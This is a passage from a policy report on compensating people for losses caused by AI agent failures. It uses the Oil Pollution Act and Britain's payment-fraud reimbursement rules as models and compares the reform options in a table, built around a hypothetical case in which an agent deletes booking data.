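In 1980 two ships collided in Louisiana and spilled a toxic chemical. A federal appeals court rejected claims by seafood restaurants, bait shops and boat rental operators because the spill had not damaged their property. But after the Exxon Valdez disaster of 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which lets any claimant recover profits lost because an oil spill damaged property or natural resources, even if someone else owned them.

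In return, the act usually caps the responsible company's strict liability, but the cap doesn't apply if the company was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule. Operators of larger ships must prove that they can pay. Claimants normally ask the company for payment first, and can sue or apply to a fund if the company hasn't paid within 90 days. A tax on oil pays for most of the fund.

The Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010 showed how expensive this can become. BP waived its $75 million liability cap and settled with businesses and residents. It expected the settlement to cost $7.8 billion in 2012, but by 2015 its estimate had passed $10 billion. BP complained that the settlement's formula paid businesses whose losses had nothing to do with the spill, but an appeals court upheld the settlement. Courts did set some limits, and in 2016 a federal judge ruled that BP did not owe compensation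 for losses from the government's pause on deep-water drilling.

A similar law for agents could make vendors strictly liable for profits lost because an agent destroyed data, whoever owned the data. With a ceiling of $1 million per failure, the vendor in the booking example would pay each rental business $5,000, and a fund could pay the other $10,000. The vendor would know its maximum liability for each failure and could insure against it. The law would not cover losses from an agent's false answer, because a false answer destroys no data. Legislators would have to choose a basis for the tax, such as a share of agent sales, because AI has no obvious unit to tax like the barrel of oil.

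#### Britain's payment fraud rules

Britain has a quicker system for smaller losses. Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse customers whom criminals trick into sending money. The rules cover consumers, charities and very small businesses, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, normally within five business days. Firms can refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable.

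The Payment Systems Regulator reported that firms returned 88% of the money lost in covered scams during the first nine months. They had returned about two thirds in 2023, under a mostly voluntary system. The effect on the amount of fraud is less clear. UK Finance, a banking trade body, counted 8% fewer scams of this type in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, but total losses from them rose 12% to £257.5 million.

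The rules give both banks a reason to stop suspicious payments. Critics worry that customers will take less care, and banks complain that the social media companies where many scams start pay nothing.

The rules would not apply if an agent sent money to the wrong account by mistake, since no criminal tricked anyone. But a legislature could use the same method and require the vendor and the deployer to each refund half. That could work well for a single missing payment. If the requirement also covered the deletion, each company would owe $1.5 million, while the deployer earns only $600,000 a year from these customers. A small software company can't absorb 200 large refunds at once the way a large bank can absorb thousands of small ones.

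### How the reforms compare

For the booking example, the most promising choice is a limited right to sue, modelled on the Oil Pollution Act and backed by compulsory insurance. Companies as well as individuals could claim compensation, and the cost would fall on a business that can prevent the failure. A ceiling on liability would make the risk easier to insure. Raising the caps would cost less to administer, but only if the deployer could pass the cost of compensation to the vendor.

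| Reform | Who gets paid in the booking example | Can the payer prevent the failure? | Can it estimate and insure its liability? | Cost to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to guard against agents' crimes and intentional torts | Probably nobody, unless the records were the businesses' property | Yes | Partly | High; each case needs a lawsuit |
| Duty based on clear safety expectations, with the malfunction doctrine | Possibly all 200 businesses, up to $15,000 each | Yes | Poorly, unless courts limit who can sue | Medium to high |
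| Vicarious liability | Probably nobody in most states | Yes | Poorly | High |
| AI LEAD Act as introduced | Sole traders, up to $15,000 each; probably not companies | Yes | Poorly; it has no ceiling | Medium; courts can award lawyers' fees |
| Minimum cap of five years' fees | All 200, up to $15,000 each if the deployer can pay | Partly; the deployer can keep backups | Yes, from the number of customers | Low |
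| Compulsory insurance alone | Nobody without a valid claim | Yes | Yes, if insurers will sell the cover | Medium |
| No-fault fund | All 200, probably for part of the loss | Only if the levy reflects each vendor's record | Yes, if the fund limits payments | Low to medium |
| Immunity in return for audits | Nobody | The vendor no longer pays | Yes | Low for courts; vendors pay for audits |
| Law modelled on the Oil Pollution Act | All 200; $5,000 from the vendor and up to $10,000 from a fund | Yes | Yes, up to the ceiling | Medium; high after a disaster |
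| Refunds modelled on Britain's fraud rules | All 200, if both companies can pay | Yes | Yes for single payments; poorly for mass failures | Low |
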